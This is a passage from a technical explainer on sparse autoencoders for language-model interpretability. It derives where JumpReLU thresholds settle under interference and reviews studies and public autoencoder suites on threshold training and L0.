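Because the curve is narrow, "off" becomes more likely than "on" again above a reading of about 4.16, even for a feature that is on half the time. A very high reading would then be evidence that the feature is off, which makes little sense when a latent's strongest activations are its most reliable.

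A simple fix is to treat the standard deviation of 0.5 as variation in the feature's own strength and add the interference to it. The variances sum to 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, so the standard deviation is about 1.12. At a threshold of 1, misses rise from 2.3% to 18.6%, while false positives stay at 15.9%.

The table compares the two versions at different firing rates. The "best" threshold gives the fewest total errors, and recall is shown in brackets.

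| Firing rate | Precision at threshold 1, original model | Best threshold, original model | Best threshold, wider "on" curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 1.17 (95%) | 1.01 (81%) |
| 10% | 41% | 1.79 (67%) | 2.15 (45%) |
| 1% | 6% | never fire | 3.27 (13%) |
| 0.1% | 0.6% | never fire | 4.25 (2%) |

The wider curve removes the cutoff at 3.4%, because a high enough reading now always favours "on". But at a firing rate of 0.1%, the best threshold detects only about 2% of the feature's appearances. A feature this rare has to be stronger relative to the interference. The best threshold detected 61% in the earlier example, which had the same firing rate but a feature strength of four times the standard deviation of the interference instead of twice.

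Rajamanoharan and colleagues write that the model "has not been empirically tested, and could be totally off". They also say that its assumption of a fixed encoder direction is clearly unrealistic for their own autoencoders, which gain much of their advantage by learning better directions.

They also point out that a threshold of 0 is good for reconstruction, because firing on interference can reduce the error, as in the earlier example with features A and B. Only the sparsity penalty pushes the threshold up. The model does not include that penalty, so its threshold of 1 was set by hand rather than learned. The JumpReLU loss of July 2024 made the threshold trainable, with a fixed penalty for each latent that fires.

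## July 2024: where the JumpReLU loss places the threshold

The gated encoder gave each latent a jump, but an L1 penalty still determined where the jump sat. In *Jumping Ahead*, published in July 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues dropped that penalty and trained each latent's threshold directly, with a loss of only two terms:

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ × (number of latents that fire)

Weak false positives, which cost almost nothing under the L1 penalty, now cost as much as strong ones.

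JumpReLU autoencoders reconstructed activations from Google's Gemma 2 9B better than gated autoencoders did at the same L0, and at least as well as TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the largest readings on each input. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) later used the same activation function and threshold training method for Google's Gemma 3 models, as did *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) for Alibaba's Qwen3.

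Rajamanoharan and colleagues derived how the average loss changes when a threshold moves, but not where the threshold settles. For an idealised latent, finding that point takes only a few more lines of algebra. The threshold settles at √λ when there is no interference, but λ can have surprisingly little effect on it when features interfere.

### Why a single example gives no gradient

Training uses gradient descent, which calculates how the loss would change if a parameter moved slightly, then moves the parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. This fails for a threshold, as it did for the gate's bias. Suppose a latent's reading on some input is 0.6. The latent fires for every threshold below 0.6 and stays at zero for every threshold above it, so the loss is flat on either side of 0.6, with a step between. Moving the threshold from 0.30 to 0.31 doesn't change the loss, so the gradient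 is zero. With a batch of 4,096 inputs, the loss has up to 4,096 steps but is still flat between them.

The loss averaged over all possible inputs has no flat stretches where readings occur, because readings vary continuously. Suppose two inputs in a thousand have readings between 0.30 and 0.31. Raising the threshold from 0.30 to 0.31 turns the latent off on those inputs. If this adds 0.05 to the reconstruction error of each one and removes a penalty of λ = 0.04, the loss on each rises by 0.01 and the average loss rises by 0.002 × 0.01 = 0.00002. Dividing by the threshold change of 0.01 gives a slope of 0.002, so training should lower the threshold.

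### The gradient of the average loss

Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive this slope exactly. Write h(r) for the density of a latent's readings over all inputs, with and without the feature. For latent i,

slope = (average of Iᵢ over inputs with zᵢ = θᵢ, minus λ) × h(θᵢ)

where Iᵢ = 2θᵢ dᵢ·(a − â).

The density h(θᵢ) says how many inputs a small move of the threshold affects. The bracket says what happens to the loss on each of them. A slight complication is that a reading exactly at the threshold is neither on nor off. Rajamanoharan and colleagues adopt the convention that the latent then counts as half on, which turns Iᵢ into

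Jᵢ = 2θᵢ dᵢ·(R − ½θᵢdᵢ)

Here the remainder R is the activation vector minus the constant c and the contributions of all other latents.

It is easy to check what Jᵢ measures. If the latent is off, the squared error is ‖R‖². If it fires with output θᵢ, the squared error is

‖R − θᵢdᵢ‖² = ‖R‖² − 2θᵢ dᵢ·R + θᵢ²‖dᵢ‖²

Jᵢ is the amount by which firing reduces the reconstruction error at the threshold. Training raises the threshold if the average reduction is less than λ, the penalty for firing, and lowers it if the average reduction is greater.

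### The kernel estimate

Each batch contains only some of the inputs, so training has to estimate the slope of the average loss over all of them. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a straight-through estimator, a standard trick for training through a step. The autoencoder computes its outputs with the real jump, but for gradients it replaces the jump's derivative with an artificial one that is nonzero only if the reading lies within a narrow window around the threshold. The window's width is called the bandwidth, ε. Inside the window, the artificial derivative with respect to the threshold is −θᵢ/ε for the latent's output and −1/ε for the count of firing latents.

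They prove that, over a batch of N inputs, these derivatives add up to

estimated slope = (1/Nε) × sum of (Iᵢ − λ) over the inputs whose reading is within ε/2 of θᵢ

This is a kernel density estimate, a way of estimating how frequent a value is by counting the observations near it. Here, each nearby observation also has a weight, Iᵢ − λ.

A single example gives little information about where the threshold should be. Suppose there is no interference and the threshold is at √λ, which is the right place for it. An input just above the threshold contributes −λ to the sum, which pushes the threshold up, and one just below contributes +λ, which pushes it down. The estimate is therefore near zero only if the window contains roughly equal numbers of both. A narrow window contains few inputs, which makes the estimate noisy. A wide window averages over readings that give little information about the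 threshold, and the estimate is biased if readings are more common on one side.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues scaled activations to a mean squared length of 1, tried several bandwidths, and found that 0.001 worked well across models and layers. Changing the window's shape made little difference.

In this recipe, only the thresholds receive a gradient from the L0 penalty. The directions and biases receive gradients only from the reconstruction loss, so the penalty does not directly turn the encoder's directions away from interfering features. A variant from Anthropic (Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025, in *Circuits Updates*) passes the artificial gradient to every parameter and replaces the L0 count with a smooth penalty.

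### The stationary condition

The following derivation starts from the formula for Jᵢ but does not appear in the paper. It makes two simplifying assumptions:

- The latent's decoder direction equals the feature's direction and has length one. Rajamanoharan and colleagues do fix the length at one in training.
- The other latents reconstruct everything else in the activation vector exactly.

The remainder R is then f·d, the feature's true strength times its direction, and the saving becomes J = 2θf − θ². The same reading θ can come from inputs with different true strengths, including zero. Write m(θ) for the mean true strength over all inputs with reading θ. The slope is zero when

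λ = 2θ·m(θ) − θ²

An equivalent form is λ = m² − (θ − m)², where m is the mean strength m(θ). Outputting m would save m², and outputting θ instead reduces that saving by (θ − m)². For the threshold to be at a minimum of the loss, the saving must also rise from below λ to above it as the reading increases past θ.

Without interference, the reading equals the true strength, so m(θ) = θ and the condition gives θ = √λ. Other fields reached this result earlier and call it hard thresholding. *Beyond ℓ₁ sparse coding in V1* (Rentzeperis, Calatroni and colleagues, 2023), a study of coding in the visual cortex, keeps a coefficient only if it exceeds the square root of the penalty. *Iterative hard-thresholding applied to optimal control problems with L⁰(Ω) control cost* (2018) has a threshold of √(2λ) instead, because its squared term has a factor of one half.

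*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves that an L1 penalty, which shrinks outputs by λ/2, also puts the threshold at λ/2. At λ = 0.04, the L1 threshold is 0.02 and the L0 threshold, √λ, is 0.2. Because of the square root, λ has to quadruple for the L0 threshold to double, and a value of λ is meaningful only relative to the scale of the activations. McDougall and colleagues rescale activations before training partly for this reason, since their raw size can differ by orders of magnitude between layers.

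When features interfere but there is no penalty (λ = 0), the condition becomes m(θ) = θ/2, apart from the trivial solution θ = 0. The threshold is the reading at which the feature's mean true strength is half the reading. At that point, the latent's two possible outputs, θ if it fires and 0 if it doesn't, are equally far from the mean strength. Reconstruction error alone can therefore produce a positive threshold, provided other latents already account for the interference.

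### A numerical case

The table assumes a feature that is present on 1% of inputs and whose strength, when present, follows a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.25. Interference follows a bell curve around zero with standard deviation σ, whether or not the feature is present, unlike in the earlier two-curve model of Rajamanoharan and colleagues. The table shows the threshold that solves the stationary condition and, in the last column, the threshold that minimizes the total number of false positives and misses.

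| Interference σ | λ = 0 | λ = 0.04 | λ = 0.25 | Fewest errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | just above 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1.97 | 1.99 | 2.17 | 1.64 |

Without interference, raising λ from 0 to 0.25 moves the threshold from 0 to 0.50. With interference of σ = 0.25, the same increase moves it only from 0.78 to 0.83. Between readings of 0.7 and 0.9, the probability that the feature is present rises from 20% to 82%, and the average effect of firing changes from increasing the reconstruction error by 0.25 to reducing it by 0.59. The threshold is the reading at which this reduction equals λ, so every λ between 0 and 0.25 places it within a narrow band.

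Interference has a much larger effect. With λ fixed at 0.04, raising σ from 0.1 to 0.5 moves the threshold from 0.40 to 1.99, about twice the feature's mean strength. Very few of the feature's appearances produce such a high reading.

Up to σ = 0.25, the thresholds for λ = 0 and λ = 0.04 are also close to the one with the fewest errors. This is partly a coincidence, because it depends on the feature's typical strength, when present, being close to the reading. In that case, m(θ) = θ/2 means that the feature is present about half the time, and a threshold there gives the fewest errors. At σ = 0.5, a reading of 2 corresponds to a mean strength of only 1.2 even when the feature is present, because readings that high usually include a lot of positive interference. Firing would overstate the feature's strength, so the loss puts the threshold above the one with the fewest errors.

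Interference can also lower the threshold slightly. At λ = 0.25, the threshold falls from 0.50 without interference to 0.46 with σ = 0.1. Strengths below 0.5 are unusual for this feature, so a reading of 0.46 more often comes from a somewhat stronger feature, with negative interference lowering the reading.

### When no threshold satisfies the condition

The saving from firing, m² − (θ − m)², is at most m². If λ exceeds the largest saving at any reading, the condition has no solution. The slope is then negative at every threshold, so raising the threshold always lowers the average loss, and the loss is lowest when the latent never fires.

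In the numerical case with σ = 0.5, the largest saving is about 0.275, at a reading of about 2.26. A λ of 0.3 exceeds this, so gradient descent would keep raising the threshold. The threshold would not go to infinity in practice, because the gradient shrinks as the density h(θ) falls towards zero above the highest readings, but by then the latent would no longer activate. Without interference, the same feature and λ would give a threshold of 0.55, and the latent would activate on about 96% of the feature's appearances.

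Even below that limit, the condition can have a second solution, which is a maximum of the loss. With σ = 0.5 and λ = 0.04, this maximum is at a reading of about 2.6. A threshold that starts above it moves up, but the thresholds in *Jumping Ahead* start close to zero and would approach the lower solution first.

If firing reduces the reconstruction error by more than λ at every positive reading, the threshold falls towards zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues train the threshold's logarithm, which keeps the threshold positive.

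Real autoencoders don't seem to silence large numbers of latents. In *Jumping Ahead*, few JumpReLU latents were dead, which the paper defines as firing on fewer than one token in ten million. The calculation holds the encoder fixed, but a real encoder can change its direction or scale while the threshold moves.

### Where readings are scarce

The stationary condition does not depend on the density h(θ), but the speed of training does. If the "off" and "on" readings form two clusters with a nearly empty gap between them, a threshold in the gap receives almost no gradient. This does no harm if the gap is completely empty, because every threshold inside it produces the same outputs.

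When the feature is rare, the threshold's position matters even within a nearly empty gap. In the numerical case with σ = 0.1, readings around 0.3 are about 90 times less common than readings around 0. But inputs without the feature are 99 times more common than inputs with it, so even the far tail of their readings matters. A threshold of 0.3 has a precision of 88%, while a threshold of 0.5 has a precision of almost 100% and still catches 97% of the feature's appearances. At 0.40, the best threshold for λ = 0.04, readings are about 1,600 times less common than at 0. The gradient is therefore weakest in the range where the threshold's exact position determines most of the errors.

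Rare features also supply few examples. *Jumping Ahead* uses a batch size of 4,096, a bandwidth of 0.001 and 8 billion training tokens. If a feature is active on one token in 100,000, with strengths spread evenly over a range of width 0.2, each firing has a 0.5% chance of landing in the window. The feature then supplies one example about every 4,900 batches, or about 400 over the whole training run.

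The paper's optimiser, Adam, divides each gradient by its recent typical size, which partly makes up for a low density. An isolated example can then move the threshold noticeably, but by at most about 0.2% with the paper's settings. Even if all 400 examples moved it in the same direction, the threshold would change by a factor of about 2.4. False positives also land in the window and move the threshold, so this estimate covers only the feature's own contribution.

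The LessWrong post *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* reports that with the original recipe, L0 hardly responds to λ for about the first billion tokens. Slow-moving thresholds may help explain this.

### What a false positive costs

Nothing in the loss refers to a false-positive rate. Under the two assumptions above, a false positive at reading θ adds θ² + λ. Staying silent at the same reading when the feature is present with strength s adds 2θs − θ² − λ compared with firing. For a feature that always has the same strength, the stationary condition is therefore the likelihood-ratio rule from earlier with a particular ratio of weights:

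h₁(θ) / h₀(θ) = ((1 − p) / p) × (θ² + λ) / (2θs − θ² − λ)

For the earlier example, with s = 1, σ = 0.25 and a feature present on one input in a thousand, λ = 0 gives a threshold of 0.92, almost the same as the 0.93 that minimises the number of errors. Raising λ to 0.5 moves the threshold to 1.00 and lowers recall from 62% to 50%. λ increases the penalty for false positives relative to misses, but the size of the increase also depends on the feature's strength.

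The resulting error rates vary widely between latents that share one λ. Here are those for the numerical case at λ = 0.04:

| Interference σ | Threshold | False positive rate | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.003% | 99% | 99.7% |
| 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.08% | 72% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 1.99 | 0.003% | 4% | 92% |

The first and last rows have the same false positive rate, but recall is 99% in one and 4% in the other. λ alone is not enough to predict either the false positive rate or the recall.

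These figures assume that the other latents reconstruct the interfering features exactly. If they don't, firing on interference can reduce the error, as it did with features A and B earlier. In the extreme case, no other latent reconstructs any of the interference, and the encoder and decoder directions are equal. The projection of the remainder onto the latent's direction then equals the reading, whatever caused it. Firing at the threshold θ therefore reduces the squared error by θ², so the threshold returns to √λ however strong the interference is. With σ = 0.25 and λ = 0.04, the threshold drops from 0.79 to 0.20. Recall rises to 99%, but the latent fires on 21% of the inputs without the feature, and its precision is below 5%.

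Real autoencoders presumably fall between these extremes. If they have far fewer latents than the model has features, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume, much of the interference comes from features that no latent reconstructs. The threshold that minimizes the loss for one latent then depends on what the rest of the autoencoder has learned.

The penalty for one more firing can also vary. McDougall and colleagues replace the plain count with a penalty that grows with the square of the distance between L0 and a target, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues had tried a similar one. With a target of 50, one more firing adds 0.84λ to the *Gemma Scope 2* penalty if 60 other latents fire on the same input. If only 40 others fire, one more firing lowers the penalty by 0.76λ, whether or not it is correct. This gives good control over the average number of firings, which differs from the share that are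 wrong.

Experiments with known features also show that a low loss does not guarantee correct detection. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) compared trained autoencoders with one built from the true feature directions. At L0 values of 1 and 5, the trained autoencoders reconstructed the data much better, even though their latents mixed several features. This mixing concerns directions more than thresholds, but a threshold trained on the same reconstruction error has the same problem.

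On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU autoencoders had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens than gated autoencoders did, and these latents tended to be harder to interpret. The L0 penalty does not specifically discourage them, because it adds the same λ to the loss for every firing, however often the latent fires. They made up less than 0.06% of the latents, or fewer than 80 out of about 131,000. But 80 such latents would account for at least eight firings on the average token, in autoencoders whose L0 was often below 100.

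## 2024 to 2026: whether training finds a good threshold

The calculations for the JumpReLU loss show where the threshold should settle. Training has to reach that value from an arbitrary starting point, using noisy gradients, while the directions that produce the readings are still changing. Experiments from 2025 suggest that a threshold that starts too low does little lasting harm, but one that is too high can leave latents pointing in the wrong directions.

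### Starting inside the noise

Rajamanoharan and colleagues start every threshold at 0.001, the same value as the bandwidth, for models ranging from one with a single layer to Gemma 2 9B. Their activations have a mean squared length of 1.

The initial threshold of 0.001 is tiny compared with the interference at the start of training, when the encoder directions are random and almost all of each latent's reading is interference. The projection of a length-1 vector in d dimensions onto a random direction is typically about 1/√d. Gemma 2 9B's activation vectors have 3,584 entries, so this is about 0.017, or 17 times the initial threshold. If readings follow a bell curve with that spread, 48% of them exceed 0.001, and an autoencoder with 131,072 latents starts with about 62,000 firing on each input.

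This estimate assumes that activations spread equally in all directions, but real activations are usually much larger in some directions than in others. The spread will therefore differ between latents, but it is unlikely to be as small as 0.001 for most of them.

As calculated earlier, an autoencoder of this size needs a threshold of about 3.2 standard deviations of interference to limit false positives to 100 per token. Here that is 0.053, or 53 times the starting value. Training adjusts the threshold's logarithm, and Adam's average step is at most about the learning rate, which is 0.00007 in the original recipe. A 53-fold rise therefore takes at least 57,000 steps, or about 230 million tokens. It probably takes longer, because the gradient gets noisier as the threshold rises. About 98 of the 4,096 readings in a batch fall inside a latent's window at the start, but at 0.053 interference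 supplies only about one reading every two batches.

The original runs lasted 8 billion tokens, which gave the thresholds plenty of time to rise, but shorter runs may be too short. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026), a study of steering language models across languages, used the same initial threshold and bandwidth but trained for only 30,000 steps, or about 123 million tokens, at a learning rate of 0.00005. If its software also trains the threshold's logarithm, the thresholds could rise only about fourfold. The encoder's biases and directions can change too, so the latents may have ended up less noisy than such a small rise would suggest.

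In the comments on the LessWrong post *JumpReLU SAEs Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, a member of the team suspected that a constant bandwidth is too narrow for some features and too wide for others. Giving each feature its own bandwidth would require a reliable way to adapt it during training. The team had also tried larger batches and momentum to reduce the noise, but neither seemed to help much.

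### Anthropic's training method

In January 2025, Conerly and colleagues described a way to train JumpReLU autoencoders. They presented it as a useful starting point for other groups and had not tested every choice separately. Their method differs from the original in four ways that affect the threshold.

The penalty affects every parameter, including the encoder's directions and biases, so training can remove a false positive by turning the latent's direction away from the interfering feature as well as by raising the threshold.

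**The penalty is smooth.** It replaces the count of firing latents with

S = Σᵢ tanh(4gᵢ‖dᵢ‖)

where gᵢ is the latent's output and ‖dᵢ‖ the length of its decoder direction. With length one, an output of 0.1 adds 0.38 to the sum, 0.5 adds 0.96, and 1 adds 0.999. For strong outputs this is almost the same as a count. Weak outputs add less, but the curve is steep there, so the penalty pushes them down without shrinking the strong ones much.

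Conerly and colleagues use a much wider window. They scale activations to an average length of √n, where n is the number of dimensions, so readings along a random direction of length one have a typical size of about 1. Their bandwidth is 2, or two standard deviations of interference, compared with 0.06 in the original recipe for Gemma 2 9B. Many more readings therefore contribute to each update, but most are far from the threshold, which biases the gradient. The stationary condition derived earlier describes this method only loosely.

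A small extra loss term penalises latents that do not fire, in proportion to how far they fall below the threshold. Conerly and colleagues found it extremely helpful for preventing dead latents. The term also lowers thresholds slightly, whether or not the silent latents' features are present.

The initial threshold is hard to compare directly because the biases also affect how often latents fire. Conerly and colleagues start the threshold's logarithm at 0.1, a threshold of about 1.1, and then choose each latent's bias so that about 10,000 of the 131,072 latents fire on each input. Each latent therefore fires on about 7.6% of inputs. If its readings follow a bell curve, the cutoff is about 1.4 standard deviations above their average.

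*Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) starts its JumpReLU thresholds at 0.5, after dividing activations by their overall standard deviation. The table puts the three starting points on one scale. It assumes 131,072 latents and 3,584 dimensions. Except for Anthropic's method, it also assumes encoder directions of length one and no bias.

| Recipe | Stated threshold | Cutoff in standard deviations of interference | Share of latents firing at the start |
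|---|---|---|---|
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues | 0.001 | 0.06 | 48% |
| *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* | 0.5 | 0.5 | 31% |
| Conerly and colleagues | about 1.1 | 1.4 | 8% |

All three start well below the 3.2 standard deviations calculated above, so each relies on training to remove most of the initial false positives.

### When L0 settles at the true value

A good test of a training method is whether it produces the right number of firings when that number isn't set in advance. *Sparse but Wrong*, an August 2025 paper by David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, ran this test on Anthropic's method, using synthetic data. The data had 50 features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 11 active per input, which is the data's true L0.

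When the researchers varied the sparsity coefficient λ, the trained autoencoders' L0 stayed near 11 over a wide range of values and moved away only at more extreme ones. In toy models like this one, autoencoders with an L1 penalty settle at the true L0 more consistently.

The plateau is encouraging, but the test was easier because all 50 feature directions were perpendicular. A latent with the correct direction had no interference, so it read zero when its feature was absent, and every threshold between zero and the feature's weakest strength gave the same firings. In the idealised calculation, the threshold without interference is √λ, so L0 should stay constant until √λ reaches the strengths of the weaker features. The experiment found roughly this pattern.

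With interference, readings from absent features would partly fill this gap, and the plateau would probably narrow or disappear. L0 is also an average, so it can match the true value when false positives and misses cancel out.

The original method can also work on synthetic data if its settings fit the data's scale. For their 2026 benchmark, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso followed the original procedure but raised both the initial threshold and the bandwidth from 0.001 to 1.0. They also adjusted λ automatically during training to reach a chosen L0. With these changes, the autoencoders performed well and had few dead latents.

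### How a high threshold distorts directions

The calculations so far have mostly been about where to put a latent's threshold when its direction is fixed. The main experiments in *Sparse but Wrong* show that the direction depends on how many latents are allowed to fire.

These experiments used BatchTopK autoencoders, which keep only the largest activations across a whole batch; a target L0 sets how many. After training, a single threshold shared by all latents replaces this selection. A lower target L0 means a higher cutoff.

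The smallest experiment had five features with perpendicular directions. Each was active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. One feature, the common partner, tended to appear with each of the other four. An autoencoder trained at an L0 of 2 learned all five directions correctly. The researchers then started another autoencoder from the correct solution and trained it at an L0 of 1.8. It moved away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each gained a component of the common partner's direction. When the researchers reversed the correlation, so that the partner tended to be absent when the others were present, those latents gained a negative component of its direction instead.

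A simple calculation shows why training produces the wrong directions. Suppose features A and B are perpendicular and have strength 1 when present, and A is present on 60% of the inputs that contain B. Suppose also that A's latent does not activate because its threshold is too high.

- If B's latent outputs only B's direction, the average squared error on inputs with B is 0.6, because A is missing from 60% of the reconstructions.
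- If it outputs B's direction plus 0.6 times A's direction, the error falls to 0.24.

The second solution reconstructs the input better, even though the latent no longer stands for B alone. If the encoder direction changes in the same way, an input with only A produces a reading of about 0.51 on B's latent, and an input with only B produces 0.86. The two features did not interfere in the original data. The high threshold on A's latent created the interference on B's latent, and B's threshold now has to account for it.

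Negative correlations have a similar effect. If A's latent misses many of A's appearances, the decoder's constant vector can partly compensate by adding a little of A on every input. That addition is usually wrong on inputs with B, where A is rare, and a negative amount of A in B's direction cancels it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso worry especially about this case because most topics in language seldom appear together. For example, a latent for French poetry could contain a negative component of "Harry Potter".

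Trained autoencoders with mixed latents can reconstruct better than a correct one. In the 50-feature model at an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73 and the correct one had 4.88. Researchers who choose between methods by plotting reconstruction against L0 would therefore reject the correct autoencoder.

Too high an L0 also led to mixed directions, but in fewer latents. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, whereas at an L0 of 5 every latent mixed several features.

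The result also depends on whether L0 is lowered or raised during training. The autoencoder learned the right features when the researchers started at an L0 of 20 and gradually lowered it to the correct 11, but many latents stayed wrong when they started at 2 and raised it to 11. Mixed directions that reconstruct well at a low L0 seem to be a local minimum that gradient descent does not easily leave.

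The toy-model result makes the low initial thresholds of the JumpReLU recipes look more sensible. Rajamanoharan and colleagues start with tens of thousands of latents firing and raise λ over the first 10,000 steps. Conerly and colleagues start with about 10,000 firing and raise λ throughout training. Both recipes approach the final L0 from above, which was the safe direction in the toy model. This evidence is indirect because the toy experiment changed the L0 of a BatchTopK autoencoder, not the thresholds of a JumpReLU one.

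### A check on Gemma 2 2B

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so *Sparse but Wrong* proposes a measure that does not require it. The measure subtracts the decoder bias from each activation vector in a batch and projects the result onto every latent's decoder direction. It then sorts all the projections in the batch from largest to smallest and takes the value at position n times the number of inputs.

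If the directions are correct, most latents should have projections near zero on any given input, because their features are absent. Directions that mix several features will produce large projections on more inputs, so a lower value of the measure suggests cleaner directions. In the 50-feature model, the measure was lowest at the true L0 of 11 for both values of n the researchers tried, but it rose only slowly as L0 increased just past 11.

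On real models, the researchers trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents at many L0 values. They compared the measure with results on a benchmark of over 100 sparse probing tasks, which test how well a simple classifier can recognise a labelled property from only a few latents.

- At layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, the measure rose sharply at low L0 and was almost flat at high L0. The bend was at about 200, close to the best probing performance.
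- At layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B, the curve had a clear minimum, and probing again peaked close to the point where the measure began its sharp rise.
- At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the minimum for BatchTopK was at an L0 of 200 to 250 for every n the researchers tried. JumpReLU autoencoders had a clear minimum there only at n = 16,000.

The agreement between two different measures is good evidence that a very low L0 damages latents, but weaker evidence for a particular best L0. With 32,768 latents, the projection at n = 16,000 is just above the median. If projections followed a bell curve around zero, it would be 0.03 standard deviations above zero, so a small change in the curve's shape or centre could shift this projection as much as a change in the curve's spread. Probing performance also depends on which properties the benchmark includes.

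A single L0 may not suit every latent. At an L0 of 750, most projections for BatchTopK were closer to zero than at 200, but there was a separate group of very large ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that some latents were firing too often while others were still firing too rarely.

JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own threshold, was much better than BatchTopK at probing when L0 was high. The researchers think each latent's threshold can stay near the right value, as L0 did in the toy model. The spread of learned thresholds grew with L0, which fits this explanation, but the two methods also use different training losses.

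The average learned threshold for JumpReLU rose with L0, although a higher L0 should require lower thresholds, as it did for BatchTopK. The encoder biases also rose, which probably explains the increase. A latent fires when its projection plus its bias exceeds the threshold, so raising the bias and the threshold by the same amount doesn't change when it fires. You therefore can't tell much about a latent's selectivity from its threshold unless you also know its bias.

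### What happens when training adds noise

Interference widens the spread of a latent's readings. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, Baker and Li (2025) widened it deliberately by adding random noise to every reading before applying the threshold. They wanted to know whether noise would push latents towards more general features, but their experiment also tests how well a learned threshold controls L0.

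They trained autoencoders with 2,048 latents on a one-layer language model with 512 dimensions. The JumpReLU version used a sparsity loss that penalised the distance from a target L0 of 256. The table gives the noise's initial size, which training could change, and the L0 the autoencoders reached. Reconstruction is the share of the activations' variance that the autoencoder reproduced.

| Initial noise (standard deviation) | L0 reached | Reconstruction |
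|---|---|---|
| None | 270 | 92% |
| 0.05 | 270 | 78% |
| 0.14 | 268 | 71% |
| 0.22 | 331 | 63% |
| 0.37 | 203 | 47% |
| 0.61 | 122 | 34% |

With little or no noise, L0 was about 5% above the target. At a noise level of 0.22 it overshot by 30%, and at the two highest levels it fell well below 256. Baker and Li attribute the low values to noise pushing readings below the threshold faster than the sparsity loss could lower it. Reconstruction may also have contributed, because every latent that fires passes its noise on to the output, which reduces the benefit of firing. Neither explanation accounts for the overshoot at 0.22.

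The noise in this experiment differs from interference in two ways that matter for the threshold. The noise is random, so the same token can produce different readings on two passes, whereas interference depends only on the activation vector and doesn't change between passes. A sparse autoencoder can also use other latents to reconstruct the features that cause interference and turn its encoder directions away from them, but it can't do either with independent noise.

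The experiment therefore shows that a learned threshold can miss its L0 target by a wide margin when readings are unreliable, even when the loss penalises the miss directly. It is still unknown whether strong interference has the same effect. The study covered one layer of one very small model, and Baker and Li call this part of it exploratory.

### Thresholds in public autoencoders

Training a full set of autoencoders for a large model is expensive, so many researchers use public ones, along with the thresholds produced by the developers' training recipes.

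For Google's *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall and colleagues keep the original initial threshold, bandwidth and scaling. Their main change is the penalty described earlier, which pushes L0 toward a target, here between 10 and 150. They also raise λ over the first 50,000 steps instead of the first 10,000.

A second penalty discourages latents from firing very often, and an aggressive version eliminated all latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* reports that all the released models use such a penalty. Its effect on individual thresholds is the opposite of the likelihood-ratio rule, which calls for a higher threshold when a feature is rare. The penalty may still be reasonable if many of these latents fire often because of false positives, but it would also suppress a latent whose feature is actually common.

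*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* also uses a bandwidth of 0.001 for its autoencoders on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with a target L0 of 80 or 160. Raising the target from 80 to 160 had little effect on how much of the activations' variance the autoencoders reconstructed, but it generally improved the language model's text predictions from the reconstructions, so the extra firings carried at least some useful information.

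*Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven Qwen models with TopK autoencoders, which don't learn a threshold. They keep the 50 or 100 largest readings on each input, so the cutoff is the smallest reading kept.

None of these suites uses Anthropic's wider window, and all have a target L0 of 160 or less, below the 200 to 250 that *Sparse but Wrong* found best for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The same paper surveyed earlier public autoencoders for various models and found that most had an L0 under 100. The best L0 may well differ for other models and layers, but if it is similar, the thresholds in these suites are too high on average, and some of their latents probably mix features that tend to occur together.

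## How interference grows with feature density, and the threshold it calls for

So far, we have assumed a value for σ, the standard deviation of the interference. We can make a first estimate of σ from the number of features the network stores (n), the number of dimensions it has (m), and the feature density (E), which is the mean number of features active on one input.

σ grows with the square root of E, and a threshold that removes most of the interference has to grow almost as fast. In a network with 10,000 features and 1,000 dimensions, such a threshold misses roughly 40% of a feature's appearances at E = 50 and more than half at E = 100.

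### The variance of interference

Suppose each feature direction is a random unit vector in m dimensions. The overlap between two of them averages zero, and its square averages 1/m, because the squared components of a unit vector along m perpendicular axes add up to 1.

An active feature j with strength fⱼ adds (wᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ to the reading for feature i. The average square of this contribution is the mean squared strength divided by m. Contributions from different features are as likely to be negative as positive, so they partly cancel, and only their squares add up:

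σ² = E × (mean squared strength) / m

The formula uses the mean squared strength rather than the variance of the strengths because a feature that always has the same strength still interferes. If strengths are spread evenly from 0 to 2, their mean square is 4/3. With 50 active features in 1,000 dimensions, σ² is 0.067 and σ is 0.258, about a quarter of the average strength.

### How much better directions can help

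Training can spread the directions more evenly than chance would, but there is a limit. Lloyd Welch published it in 1974: for n directions of length one in m dimensions, the mean squared overlap is at least

(n − m) / (m(n − 1))

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give a short proof. In outline:

- Put all the overlaps in an n × n matrix. Each diagonal entry is a direction's overlap with itself, which is 1, so the eigenvalues add up to n.
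- The directions lie in m dimensions, so at most m eigenvalues are nonzero.
- The squares of all the entries add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues. This sum is smallest when m eigenvalues are equal, at n/m each, and it is then n²/m.
- Subtracting the n diagonal entries leaves at least n(n − m)/m for the n(n − 1) overlaps between different features.

The triangle and the pentagon from the toy model both reach the bound, which is 0.25 (0.5²) for three directions in a plane and 0.375 (the average of 0.309² and 0.809²) for five.

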